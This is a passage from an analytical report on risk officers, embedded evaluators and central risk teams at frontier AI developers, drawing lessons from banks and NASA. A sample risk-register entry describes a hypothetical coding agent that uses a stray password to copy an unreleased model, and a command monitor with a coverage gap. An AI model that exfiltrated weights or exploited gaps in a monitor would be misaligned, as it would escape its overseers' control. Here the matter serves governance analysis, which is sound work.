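*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) provides the main evidence against the fifth premise. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced policies to control banks' risk-taking, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. Those banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then rose sharply. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a pool of mortgages or an interest rate, and banks can use them to reduce risk or to take more of it. The study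 covered the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new kinds of derivative.

Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the risk officers arrived wanting to maximise returns for a given amount of risk. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell says they "rebranded" themselves and cut banks' safety margins because they thought unused room for error did nothing for shareholders. Derivatives helped them raise risk to the limit the rules allowed. If this is right, it is mainly a problem for the second premise, because the assessors had taken on the outlook of the business they were supposed to check.

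The other explanation is that once a senior person was appointed to oversee risk, everyone else assumed that somebody was already handling it. In an article from the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that managers in other departments then had less reason to police their own behaviour. Psychologists call a related effect moral licensing, in which doing something responsible makes people feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards.

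The pattern across banks fits both explanations, but it also fits a third, which is that banks planning to trade more derivatives may have hired risk officers to manage the added risk. The study is a serious warning, but only weak evidence that risk officers made their colleagues careless.

The finding by Pernell and colleagues also seems to conflict with that of Ellul and Yerramilli, who found that banks with stronger risk functions were less active in trading derivatives. The results may differ because Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli used an index meant to measure how much power the risk function had. A bank that appoints an officer with no real power could get the false reassurance without the check, which would be worse than having no risk officer. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies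 used different samples and measures, but a developer considering a purely symbolic appointment should worry about it.

Monitoring can backfire in other ways. Berg describes experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people put in less effort when they saw monitoring as an attempt to control them. Brown and colleagues, also cited by Berg, found that loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating the parts of their assessments that were hardest to verify.

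At Berg's bank, these side effects were evidently smaller than the benefits, since the lower default rate already reflects any carelessness in the applications that loan officers sent for review. But those officers had a reason to be careful, because they knew that a particular colleague would read each application and could refuse it. A trader who hears that the bank has hired a chief risk officer has no such reason. An AI developer could check for the same problem by measuring whether product teams do less of their own testing after a risk officer arrives.

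### Outside evaluators inside the company

Some critics would say that no employee is truly independent, because the company pays the risk officer's salary, decides on promotions and can dismiss the officer. Any employee would also fail Anthropic's standard for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

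Berg's risk managers would have failed it as well, yet they reduced defaults because the bank wanted fewer bad loans. The bank's conflict was with its own loan officers, so it could pay someone else to represent its interests. At an AI company, the conflict may be between the whole company and everyone outside it. A risk officer could be honest, well paid and loyal to the company, and still accept a risk that the public would reject. The objection is strongest here because choosing a better employee would not solve the problem.

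Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the original pledge in September. In his essay, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Ball). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The evaluators would have access like an employee's and would verify a company's safety practices and risk controls, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Amodei argues that without such evaluators, the public has little reason to trust what AI companies say about safety.

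Some of these evaluators have already started. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have also moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

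The evaluators see more than they can publish. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement of itself, but they still can't check the reasoning.

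OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One is Apollo, which will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

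Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Mowshowitz adds that one assessor, Goodfire, seems to be doing something close to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Embedded evaluators seem more useful alongside an internal risk function than in place of one. Anthropic says they can assess how the company operates, find blind spots and report incidents, but its description gives them no power to delay a launch. A team with four months and a fixed set of questions will also miss many decisions that a permanent risk team would see. The evaluators can tell the public whether the company kept its commitments, and they could check whether it properly answered the internal team's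 objections.

Embedded evaluators also depend on several of the same premises as internal risk functions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see, and no settled way to fund them. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluators, they will have some of the dependence that critics see in employees. A company's own staff might also relax because METR is watching, just as bank managers may have relaxed because a chief risk officer was. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability, which is the right principle, but stating it won't prevent staff from relaxing.

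### From mortgages to catastrophes

Berg could measure the effect of risk managers because there were thousands of loans to compare, and a few per cent of them defaulted within two years. AI companies could count their frequent, smaller failures in the same way, but the main reason to want a strong risk function is the possibility of a rare disaster.

Suppose that an AI company without a risk function has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that a risk function halves this. Ten companies operating for ten years would have about a 61% chance of no catastrophe with risk functions and about a 37% chance without them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk functions worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, a researcher would need about 4,700 company-years of data with a risk function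 and as many without.

Bank studies of extreme losses have this problem too. The banks studied by Aebi and colleagues and by Ellul and Yerramilli went through the same financial crisis, so they provide much less information about rare disasters than the same number of separate crises would. A risk function that helped in 2008 might have been good at spotting mortgage risk in particular.

Serious AI incidents are rare, which also makes it harder for assessors to learn from their mistakes. A risk manager who approves too many bad mortgages will see some of them default within a couple of years, but someone who approves AI releases might make the same serious mistake several times before it causes harm, and could take the good outcomes as proof of good judgement.

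The bank studies also measure only the banks' own losses, so they can't show whether a risk function would protect the public.

Some of the evidence from banks should still apply to AI companies. Rewards probably distort risk estimates in AI companies much as they do in banks, and perhaps more, since there is less hard data to check the estimates against. Opposing incentives plausibly help in both places too. But there is no good reason to expect the effect to be the same size, so Berg's reduction of more than half should not be used to estimate how much safer a risk officer would make an AI company.

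Developers could produce better evidence without waiting for a disaster. They could plant known flaws in some safety reports and count how many the risk team finds. They could also send a random half of minor product changes for independent review and compare how many changes in each half later cause problems. These tests would mostly measure how well review catches ordinary failures, but a risk team that kept missing planted flaws would be hard to trust to review a launch.

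## The executive risk officer's authority and resources

For a risk officer to be more than symbolic, a developer has to decide what authority and resources the officer gets. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks partly on whether they had an executive risk officer who answers for whether the risk management process works, does not own the risks, and has enough resources. Such an officer has failed if the evaluators run a weak test and nobody notices.

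Few frameworks described an executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well for a badly designed role.

### What banking rules give the officer

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) recommends that the chief risk officer of a large bank have access to any information the job requires and take part in major decisions, such as those on strategy, new products and pay. The officer should not run any business that earns revenue or hold a second senior post, such as head of finance. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and should be able to meet the officer without other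 executives present. A bank that removes its officer should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

The Federal Reserve's 2014 rule is binding but shorter. The chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The rule does not require the board to approve the officer's dismissal. When the Federal Reserve relaxed other standards for mid-sized banks in 2019, it kept the requirement to have a chief risk officer.

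Neither document gives the officer a veto over individual decisions.

### The officer's powers

An AI developer that followed the Basel principles would have to show its risk officer more than the final safety report, including tests that researchers ran but left out of it, early versions of the model, and records of how staff already use the model inside the company. The officer should be able to get these without asking the head of research, who would otherwise learn what the officer was looking into and could delay the request.

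Consulting the risk officer helps only if it happens before the decision, because an executive who has already announced a launch date will find it hard to change course. A company could enforce the officer's right to be consulted by treating every approval as invalid until the officer has given a written opinion, for or against. The opinion would not be binding, but nobody could approve a launch while the officer was still waiting for test results. The officer would also need a deadline, since otherwise they could block a launch by never writing the opinion.

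The officer also needs a way to reach the directors without going through the chief executive. Regular private meetings, for example every quarter, are better than a right to request one, because everybody would see a request as a sign that the officer has a complaint. Regular meetings let the officer raise a concern without first provoking a conflict.

These powers are worth less if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using them. Requiring board approval for a dismissal helps, as long as the directors ask the officer for their account. Public disclosure helps too, although a company can describe almost any departure as a personal decision. Pay can discourage objections just as effectively. An officer who holds $10 million in shares and expects a launch to raise the share price by 5% would give up $500,000 by stopping it. A fixed salary, or a bonus based on the accuracy of the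 officer's past assessments, would avoid this.

### Staff, skill and computing power

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the risk officer has enough resources. One practical check is whether the officer's staff could repeat the most important safety test before a launch without borrowing people or machines from the team that wants to launch.

To test a model before its release, the risk officer's staff would need access to it, and often to an unusually dangerous version of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required evaluators to test versions of models without safety training, because a model's refusals can hide its capabilities. Security staff have good reason to limit access to such versions, so the company should decide in advance which of the officer's staff can use them.

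The staff would also need to know how to get the best performance out of a model. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it had disclosed the gap in its internal report. Without that disclosure, an officer with no technical staff would have been unlikely to detect the gap from the scores.

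Computing power may be the hardest resource to secure, since every other team wants it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received anything close to that amount. Superalignment was a research team, but a risk officer with a similar promise would face the same problem. The company could instead reserve machines for the officer's staff and let the staff decide when to use them.

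Developers can estimate how much staff safety work will need. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected its tougher security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. But neither that version nor the current one sets a number for the staff of the Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic's closest equivalent to an executive risk officer.

### Three officers face the same launch

Imagine three companies about to release the same model, whose launch teams have all missed a serious flaw in its safeguards. Ana, the risk officer at the first company, can veto the launch but has no staff, so she relies on the launch team's summary. Ben, at the second, has skilled staff and regular access to the board, but no veto. Chloe, at the third, has a veto, skilled staff and regular access to the board, but her shares gain value from every launch and the chief executive can dismiss her.

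To change the decision, an officer has to notice the flaw, object to the launch and win the argument. The invented probabilities below illustrate how the officer's powers and resources work together.

| Officer | Notices the flaw | Objects, having noticed | Wins, having objected | Changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: veto, no staff | 20% | 90% | 100% | 18% |
| Ben: staff and board access, no veto | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
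| Chloe: all of these, but conflicted | 80% | 30% | 100% | 24% |

On these numbers, Ben does best despite being the only one without a veto. But if directors backed him only a quarter of the time, he would do no better than Ana. Chloe would overtake him if she objected more than 45% of the time.

The easiest improvement is probably at Chloe's company. If the board changed her pay and took over the power to dismiss her, she might object as often as the others, which would raise her chance of changing the decision to 72%. Ana's company would have to hire a team, and Ben's would have to give him more power or find more receptive directors.

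Ana and Chloe can also falsely reassure their colleagues by approving the launch, because Ana has no way to check and Chloe has reasons to keep quiet.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 when depositors tried to withdraw money faster than it could raise cash. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve reviewed the failure the following month. For about eight months of 2022, while rates were rising quickly, the bank had no chief risk officer, even though a Federal Reserve rule required its parent company to have one.

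In April 2022, as the previous officer stepped down, the bank changed its model of interest rate risk to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. The Federal Reserve found the new assumption poorly supported. A risk officer should contest changes like this. An AI developer could similarly switch to a safety test that is easier to pass after a model shows alarming capabilities on the old one.

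The vacant risk officer post probably wasn't the main cause of the bank's collapse. The bank had breached its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a risk officer, and had bought many of the bonds before 2022. It also rewarded executives for short-term earnings, with no measure of risk. An officer appointed in May 2022 would have inherited most of the problem and might have done no better than the last one.

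Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 after Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, made huge bets on a few shares and could not cover its losses. The bank's staff had seen the danger but did not stop it. A report by the law firm Paul, Weiss for a committee of the bank's board described repeated breaches of the limits on Archegos over many months. After Archegos exceeded its limit under a scenario of a severe market crash, the bank began to use a milder scenario called "Bad Week".

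In February 2021 the bank proposed terms that would have required Archegos to put up more collateral. Archegos kept postponing the conversation, and in March, before Archegos had responded to the proposal, the bank paid it $2.4 billion. The bank had a contractual right to demand more collateral at short notice, but didn't use it. It had earned only about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so the loss was more than 300 times that year's revenue.

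The investigators found no fraud at Credit Suisse. They blamed both the business and the risk staff, citing a shortage of experienced people and a failure to escalate. A veto for the chief risk officer would have made little difference unless somebody had told that officer about the problem clearly and in time. Of the stages illustrated by the imagined officers above, the bank mostly failed at objecting. It needed experienced staff who expected their superiors to back them against a profitable part of the bank.

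### Should the officer have a veto?

An officer without a veto can find a flaw, explain it well and still be overruled. The chief executive who hears the dispute usually wants the launch too, and directors may hesitate to overrule managers on a technical question. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks do not make clear who has the final decision or the right to veto it, so an officer might discover the limits of the job in the middle of a dispute.

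The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a strong argument for giving real power to the people who check for risks. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Safety staff attended the important meetings but did not raise questions independently. They also depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

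The case against a veto is that an officer who must approve every launch becomes partly responsible for each one. Having approved a model, the officer has a personal reason to believe it is safe and to play down later signs that it isn't. An officer who expects to be able to use the veto only once or twice a year may also let a doubtful launch through to save the veto for a worse one, and the board would not see this trade-off.

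The accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Shuttle managers would still run the missions, but they could no longer waive a requirement that was delaying them.

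An AI developer could copy this arrangement. If its safety framework required a filter to survive two weeks of attack by a separate team, the head of product could launch once the filter had passed. To launch without a pass, the head of product would need an exception from the risk officer. The officer would share responsibility for exceptions but not for ordinary launches.

This works only if the standard is clear enough for people to agree on whether a model meets it. Otherwise, a head of product can interpret the standard generously and avoid asking for an exception. Shuttle parts had detailed specifications, but AI safety frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", and Stelling and colleagues found that most leave room for discretion over serious steps such as pausing development.

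In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam still posed a danger. Neither could veto the launch, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the launch damaged the shuttle. The two officials kept their objections on record but did not appeal, and the public knew who had made the decision and why. Discovery returned safely, but that does not prove Griffin right, since even a reckless launch will usually succeed.

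Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance, a bank's head of risk management should be able to challenge decisions, and the reasons for any objection should be recorded. Each bank can choose whether to add a veto over decisions made below its top management body, such as a particular loan. If it does, it has to define what the veto covers, how managers can appeal, and how the top body gets involved.

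At a frontier AI developer, letting the executive risk officer halt a launch temporarily, with an appeal to the board, seems better than giving the officer a permanent veto or no veto at all. The halt could last ten days, for example, and only the board could end it early, giving written reasons. The power should also cover training and internal use, because a model can cause problems inside the company before its public release.

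Such a stop would still depend on directors who can follow a technical dispute at short notice. If the board always sided with the chief executive, the stop would only cause a ten-day delay.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version of the framework on December 2.

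The officer is responsible for implementing the policy and has six listed duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company has broken the policy
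- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

Under the second duty, the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. By the definitions used for other companies above, the officer jointly owns risks and also runs the risk management process. This conflicts with the idea of an executive risk officer who owns no risks, even though Anthropic scored far higher than any other company for having such an officer.

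Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether the officer has a veto, because it has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If a launch needs approval from both, either can block it. If the chief executive's decision prevails, the officer has strong influence but can't block the launch. Most of the challenge has to come from others, such as the employees Anthropic asks to look for weaknesses in its risk assessments.

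The officer can trigger an outside review of some reports on highly capable models without anyone else's agreement. When such a report leaves out so much that readers cannot properly judge the risk, Anthropic must have outsiders review the full version. This requirement applies if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges the omissions to be that serious.

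### What changed between versions

Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the officer had the broader purpose of "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure the policy was well designed and working. That made it easier for the officer to object to a launch that complied with the policy but still looked dangerous. Version 2.2 also let the officer order a full assessment of a model at any time, and limit further training when a model fell just below a danger threshold. The current version omits both powers, partly because Anthropic rebuilt the threshold system they were part of.

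The chief executive and the officer also used to have to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before going ahead. Now they share their decisions promptly after approving a risk report. Directors who hear about a decision afterwards can still ask to reverse it, but by then the company may have released the model. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers.

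Other changes reduce the officer's control over complaints. Under version 2.2, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the officer, who had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk. Staff can now choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company, rather than the officer specifically, must now tell the board about serious cases. These changes are sensible because someone who approves releases should not be the only person to hear that a release broke the rules.

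Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite of its policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but the rewrite also made the policy less definite. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now offers recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone, and it relies more on written arguments that the risks are justified. Judging whether such an argument is good enough takes more discretion than enforcing a firm rule, so it matters more who the officer is and what else that person wants.

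### Who has held the post

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was the company's first Responsible Scaling Officer while also serving as chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling at the time, so the officer was probably not meant to do the work alone. McCandlish later became chief architect and remained in charge of pretraining, the large first stage of building a model.

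Both men therefore held the post alongside a senior role in technology or science. The Basel principles would not allow this at a large bank, and the European code's example allocation of responsibilities similarly separates monitoring systemic risk from research.

| | Basel principles (2015) | Federal Reserve rule | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in decisions | Takes part in major decisions | Oversees risk limits and controls | Approves relevant decisions |
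| Access to the board | Direct, including without executives | Reports to the risk committee as well as the chief executive | Shares decisions with the board after approving risk reports |
| Dismissal | Board or risk committee approves | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Pay | Board or risk committee approves | Must support objective assessment | No specific rule |
| Second senior post | Should not have one | No specific rule | No specific rule |

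There is a reasonable case for choosing someone like Kaplan, because a chief science officer understands the models, can find out what is happening in the laboratory, and has enough standing to tell the chief executive that a launch should wait. Few risk specialists hired from a bank could do any of this on their first day. Kaplan might well catch more problems than an outsider with no technical staff.

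A co-founder is also hard to push aside. After Anthropic sells shares to the public, its seven co-founders, including Kaplan and the chief executive, will initially be the only members of a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives Kaplan more security than most risk officers have, but a successor from outside the group would not have it.

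Kaplan's conflict of interest is just as real. As a co-founder, he has spent years building the company and presumably owns a good deal of it, and as chief science officer he has likely helped shape the models under review. Among the imagined officers, he resembles Chloe, but he is much better protected from dismissal and may have an even larger stake in each launch. Keeping a scientist of his standing as a joint decision-maker would be easier to defend if Anthropic also had a separate executive who ran no research and had a duty to challenge both approvers.

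Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks this would help. The pause is good evidence that Amodei will accept a commercial cost for safety, but outsiders can learn little from it about the Responsible Scaling Officer's power, because a chief executive who wants to slow down does not need anyone else's veto. The officer's power would matter most if the chief executive wanted to go ahead and the officer did not.

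### When safety leaders leave

A company can lose much of its risk officer's influence when that person leaves. Johannes Heidecke was the head of safety whose work OpenAI merged with research in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Two days earlier, Chang (2026) had reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. The two articles may describe the same departure.

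Mia Glaese is the new vice president for research and safety, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. OpenAI justifies the merger by arguing that good safety decisions require understanding what models can do, and that good research decisions require understanding how they affect safety. The merger does not remove the need for a separate risk officer, but the argument for it is serious, because safety staff inside research teams may hear about a problem months before a separate department would, when it is easier to fix.

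The same article lists eight leaders who have left OpenAI's safety teams in recent years. They include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team and left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

High turnover is a problem whatever causes it, because a new head of safety has to learn which test results colleagues distrusted, which promises product managers made in exchange for earlier approvals, and which objections nobody answered. The head of product may have been there throughout and has little reason to bring any of this up. Eight departures do not by themselves show that OpenAI neglects safety, though. AI researchers change jobs often, rivals pay a great deal for them, and some of the eight may have left for reasons unrelated to how the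 company treats risk. A fair comparison would need the departure rate among OpenAI's other leaders.

A developer could limit the damage from a risk officer's departure with a few rules that take few resources. It could name a deputy who takes over the officer's powers on the day the post falls vacant, and forbid major launches when neither the officer nor the deputy is available. It could keep a list of unanswered objections, each of which stays open until a successor or the board closes it. The board could also interview every departing officer without the chief executive present. The interview is more useful if the officer is free to speak afterwards, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

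## What a central risk team does

An executive risk officer can't follow every test, safeguard and launch, so the officer's staff, called the central risk function or central risk team, do most of the daily work. Stelling and colleagues define this as a team that "coordinates and manages all risk management processes". None of the twelve safety frameworks they scored described a complete one. Risk owners, not the team, remain responsible for individual risks.

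Without a central risk team, a company can easily leave no one responsible for a risk. Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* points out that it is not always clear whether researchers, lawyers or a governance team should manage the risks of an AI system. Each group may assume that another is dealing with them.

### A sample entry in the risk register

The team's main tool is the risk register, a list of the company's known risks with an owner, an estimate and a plan for each. The hypothetical entry below concerns an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision.

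| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A coding agent finds a password in the company's code and uses it to copy an unreleased model |
| Owner | Head of research |
| Severity | 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Chance without safeguards | 20% a year |
| Safeguard | A monitor that stops suspicious commands |
| Chance with the safeguard, owner's estimate | 2% a year |
| Chance with the safeguard, central team's estimate | 6.5% a year |
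| Company's tolerance at severity 4 | 3% a year |
| Warning sign | More than five attempts in a week to use a stray password (seven last week) |
| Safeguard required once the warning sign appears | The monitor stops 90% of planted attempts on every machine |
| Promised fix | Extend the monitor to the overnight machines by September 30 |
| Status | Open; goes to the executive risk officer if the fix is late |

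*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* calls the warning sign a key risk indicator and the required performance a key control indicator. Writing both down in advance makes it harder for the owner to dismiss seven attempts as too few to matter.

### From definitions to reports

The team's work starts before anyone writes an entry, because "severity 4" has to mean the same thing in every division. The chipmaker Nvidia scores each hazard from 1 to 64, as Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. The formula is:

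Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other four terms from 0.5 to 2. A likely, permanent and sudden harm that strikes at random because of a hidden fault scores 64. Nvidia's engineers can use the scale to compare very different hazards, such as a biased model and an insecure one. But no term measures how many people a hazard would hurt, so a sudden, permanent harm to one person could score as high as the same harm to a million. A developer worried about catastrophes would have to add a term for the number of people harmed.

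The team also decides which kinds of risk people should look for. The *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) from NAVER, a South Korean internet company, listed two kinds, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. In July 2026, NAVER replaced this list with the nine categories in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). Each pairs one of three groups to protect (users, the public and the AI service ecosystem) with one of three aims (physical safety, economic value and preventing unjust discrimination). The new framework no longer mentions loss of control by name. An employee could still file such a risk under the public's physical safety, but the list wouldn't prompt anyone to consider it.

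Once a risk is in the register, the team checks that it has an owner. Coding agents are a typical hard case because researchers run them, security staff issue the passwords and an infrastructure team looks after the machines, so each group could reasonably say the risk belongs to another. The central team makes them agree on one owner, and asks the chief executive to choose if they can't. Safety frameworks are weak on naming risk owners. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 75%, but seven of the twelve developers they assessed scored 10% or less.

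The owner then writes an assessment and the central team reviews it. In the sample entry, the head of research reasoned that the monitor stops 90% of attempts, which would cut a 20% risk to 2%. The central team asked where the monitor runs and found that it misses the quarter of jobs that run on overnight machines. If attempts are equally likely on every job, the monitor stops only 67.5% of them, and the remaining risk is 6.5%, more than double the company's tolerance. The team needed access to the list of machines to find this, but not deep knowledge of AI.

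A central risk team can sometimes find problems in an assessment just by checking the arithmetic. Simkin and colleagues include a sample assessment of disinformation, which scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after, but no combination of Nvidia's published scores produces 49. The nearest possible total is 48, and reducing that to 5 would require, among other things, cutting the frequency of the harm from "high" to "very low". The only listed safeguard that reduces frequency is a filter that blocks toxic prompts. The error is harmless here because the example is only a template. In a real register, a central team should notice the impossible score and ask for evidence that the filter can reduce frequency that much.

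After the review, the team tracks the promised fix. It should ask for proof, such as a new test on the overnight machines, because an engineer may mark the job as done after installing the monitor but before anyone knows whether it works. If the team has no proof by September 30, it escalates the problem to the executive risk officer under the rule in the entry. An automatic rule helps because a junior team member might otherwise hesitate to report the head of research.

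Finally, the team prepares reports for senior management and the board. It chooses which entries they see and combines the rest into a readable summary, which is difficult when the entries are based on different kinds of evidence.

### Teams that look similar

Several other teams would know something about the coding agent, and a company might think one of them already does the central team's job.

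Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave well. They may have invented the monitor, which would make them poor judges of whether it is good enough, and many would rather improve it than chase colleagues about overdue fixes. Security staff protect the company's systems from theft and intrusion. They are responsible for part of this problem because they issue the passwords, and their usual work covers only some of the ways a model can cause harm.

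A trust and safety team deals with customers who misuse a product, for example to run scams, so it might never hear about an agent that only employees use. Legal compliance staff would ask whether the company has to report an incident to a regulator, but a lawful launch can still exceed the company's risk tolerance.

Internal audit is the function most easily confused with a central risk team, because both review other people's work. The central team takes part while a decision is still being made and helps owners write better assessments. Internal auditors later check whether the central team did this properly.

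All these teams can supply entries and evidence for the register. The central team's particular job is to look for risks that none of them covers, such as the machines without a monitor.

### Where the risk staff should sit

A company can put its risk staff in one central team or place them inside its divisions, where they report either to the division's head or to the centre.

| Design | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
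|---|---|---|---|
| One central team | Sees the whole company, but learns about each project late and second-hand | Strong, because no division controls pay or promotion | Slow when many projects wait for the same reviewers |
| Staff in each division, under its head | Knows the project well, but not the risks in other divisions | Weak, because the head who wants the launch is also their boss | Fast |
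| Staff in each division, reporting to the centre | Knows the project and can compare it with others | Fairly strong, though friendships and loyalties form | Fast for ordinary questions, slower when the centre has to decide |

The third design seems best in theory, but it needs the most people, and each of them has to satisfy two groups. An embedded reviewer who works with the launch team every day may find it hard to object to the launch, even if the central team pays their salary. The central team could move reviewers to a new division every year or two, as rotation helped with the loan officers who were reluctant to report bad news. But each move would lose some of the knowledge that justified embedding them.

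A company of 300 people is probably too small to put risk specialists in each division. Suppose it has six divisions and can afford three specialists, or 1% of its staff. Spreading them out would leave half the divisions without one, and nobody could cover for a specialist on holiday. Keeping the three together makes more sense, especially since they can ask any project team about its work in person. They could borrow reviewers from divisions with no stake in a launch and hire outside experts for subjects such as biology.

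Some companies may struggle to employ even three specialists. Ya Xu, then LinkedIn's head of data and AI, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* that good risk management takes resources and expertise that not every company can afford. This is a fair point about a small firm that uses AI to sort invoices, but it applies much less to a frontier AI developer, because a model built by 300 people can be as dangerous as one built by 5,000. The size of the risk team should depend on what the models can do as well as on the company's headcount.

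A company of 5,000 that assigned 1% of its staff to risk would have 50 people for the work. If they all sat in one office, they would depend on thousands of colleagues to tell them what was going on, and small requests would wait behind big launches. The company would do better to place perhaps 35 of them in the divisions and keep 15 at the centre. The centre would set the risk scales, maintain the risk register and decide the embedded staff's pay and promotion. It would also need a few people able to rerun tests.

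### Nvidia's power to intervene

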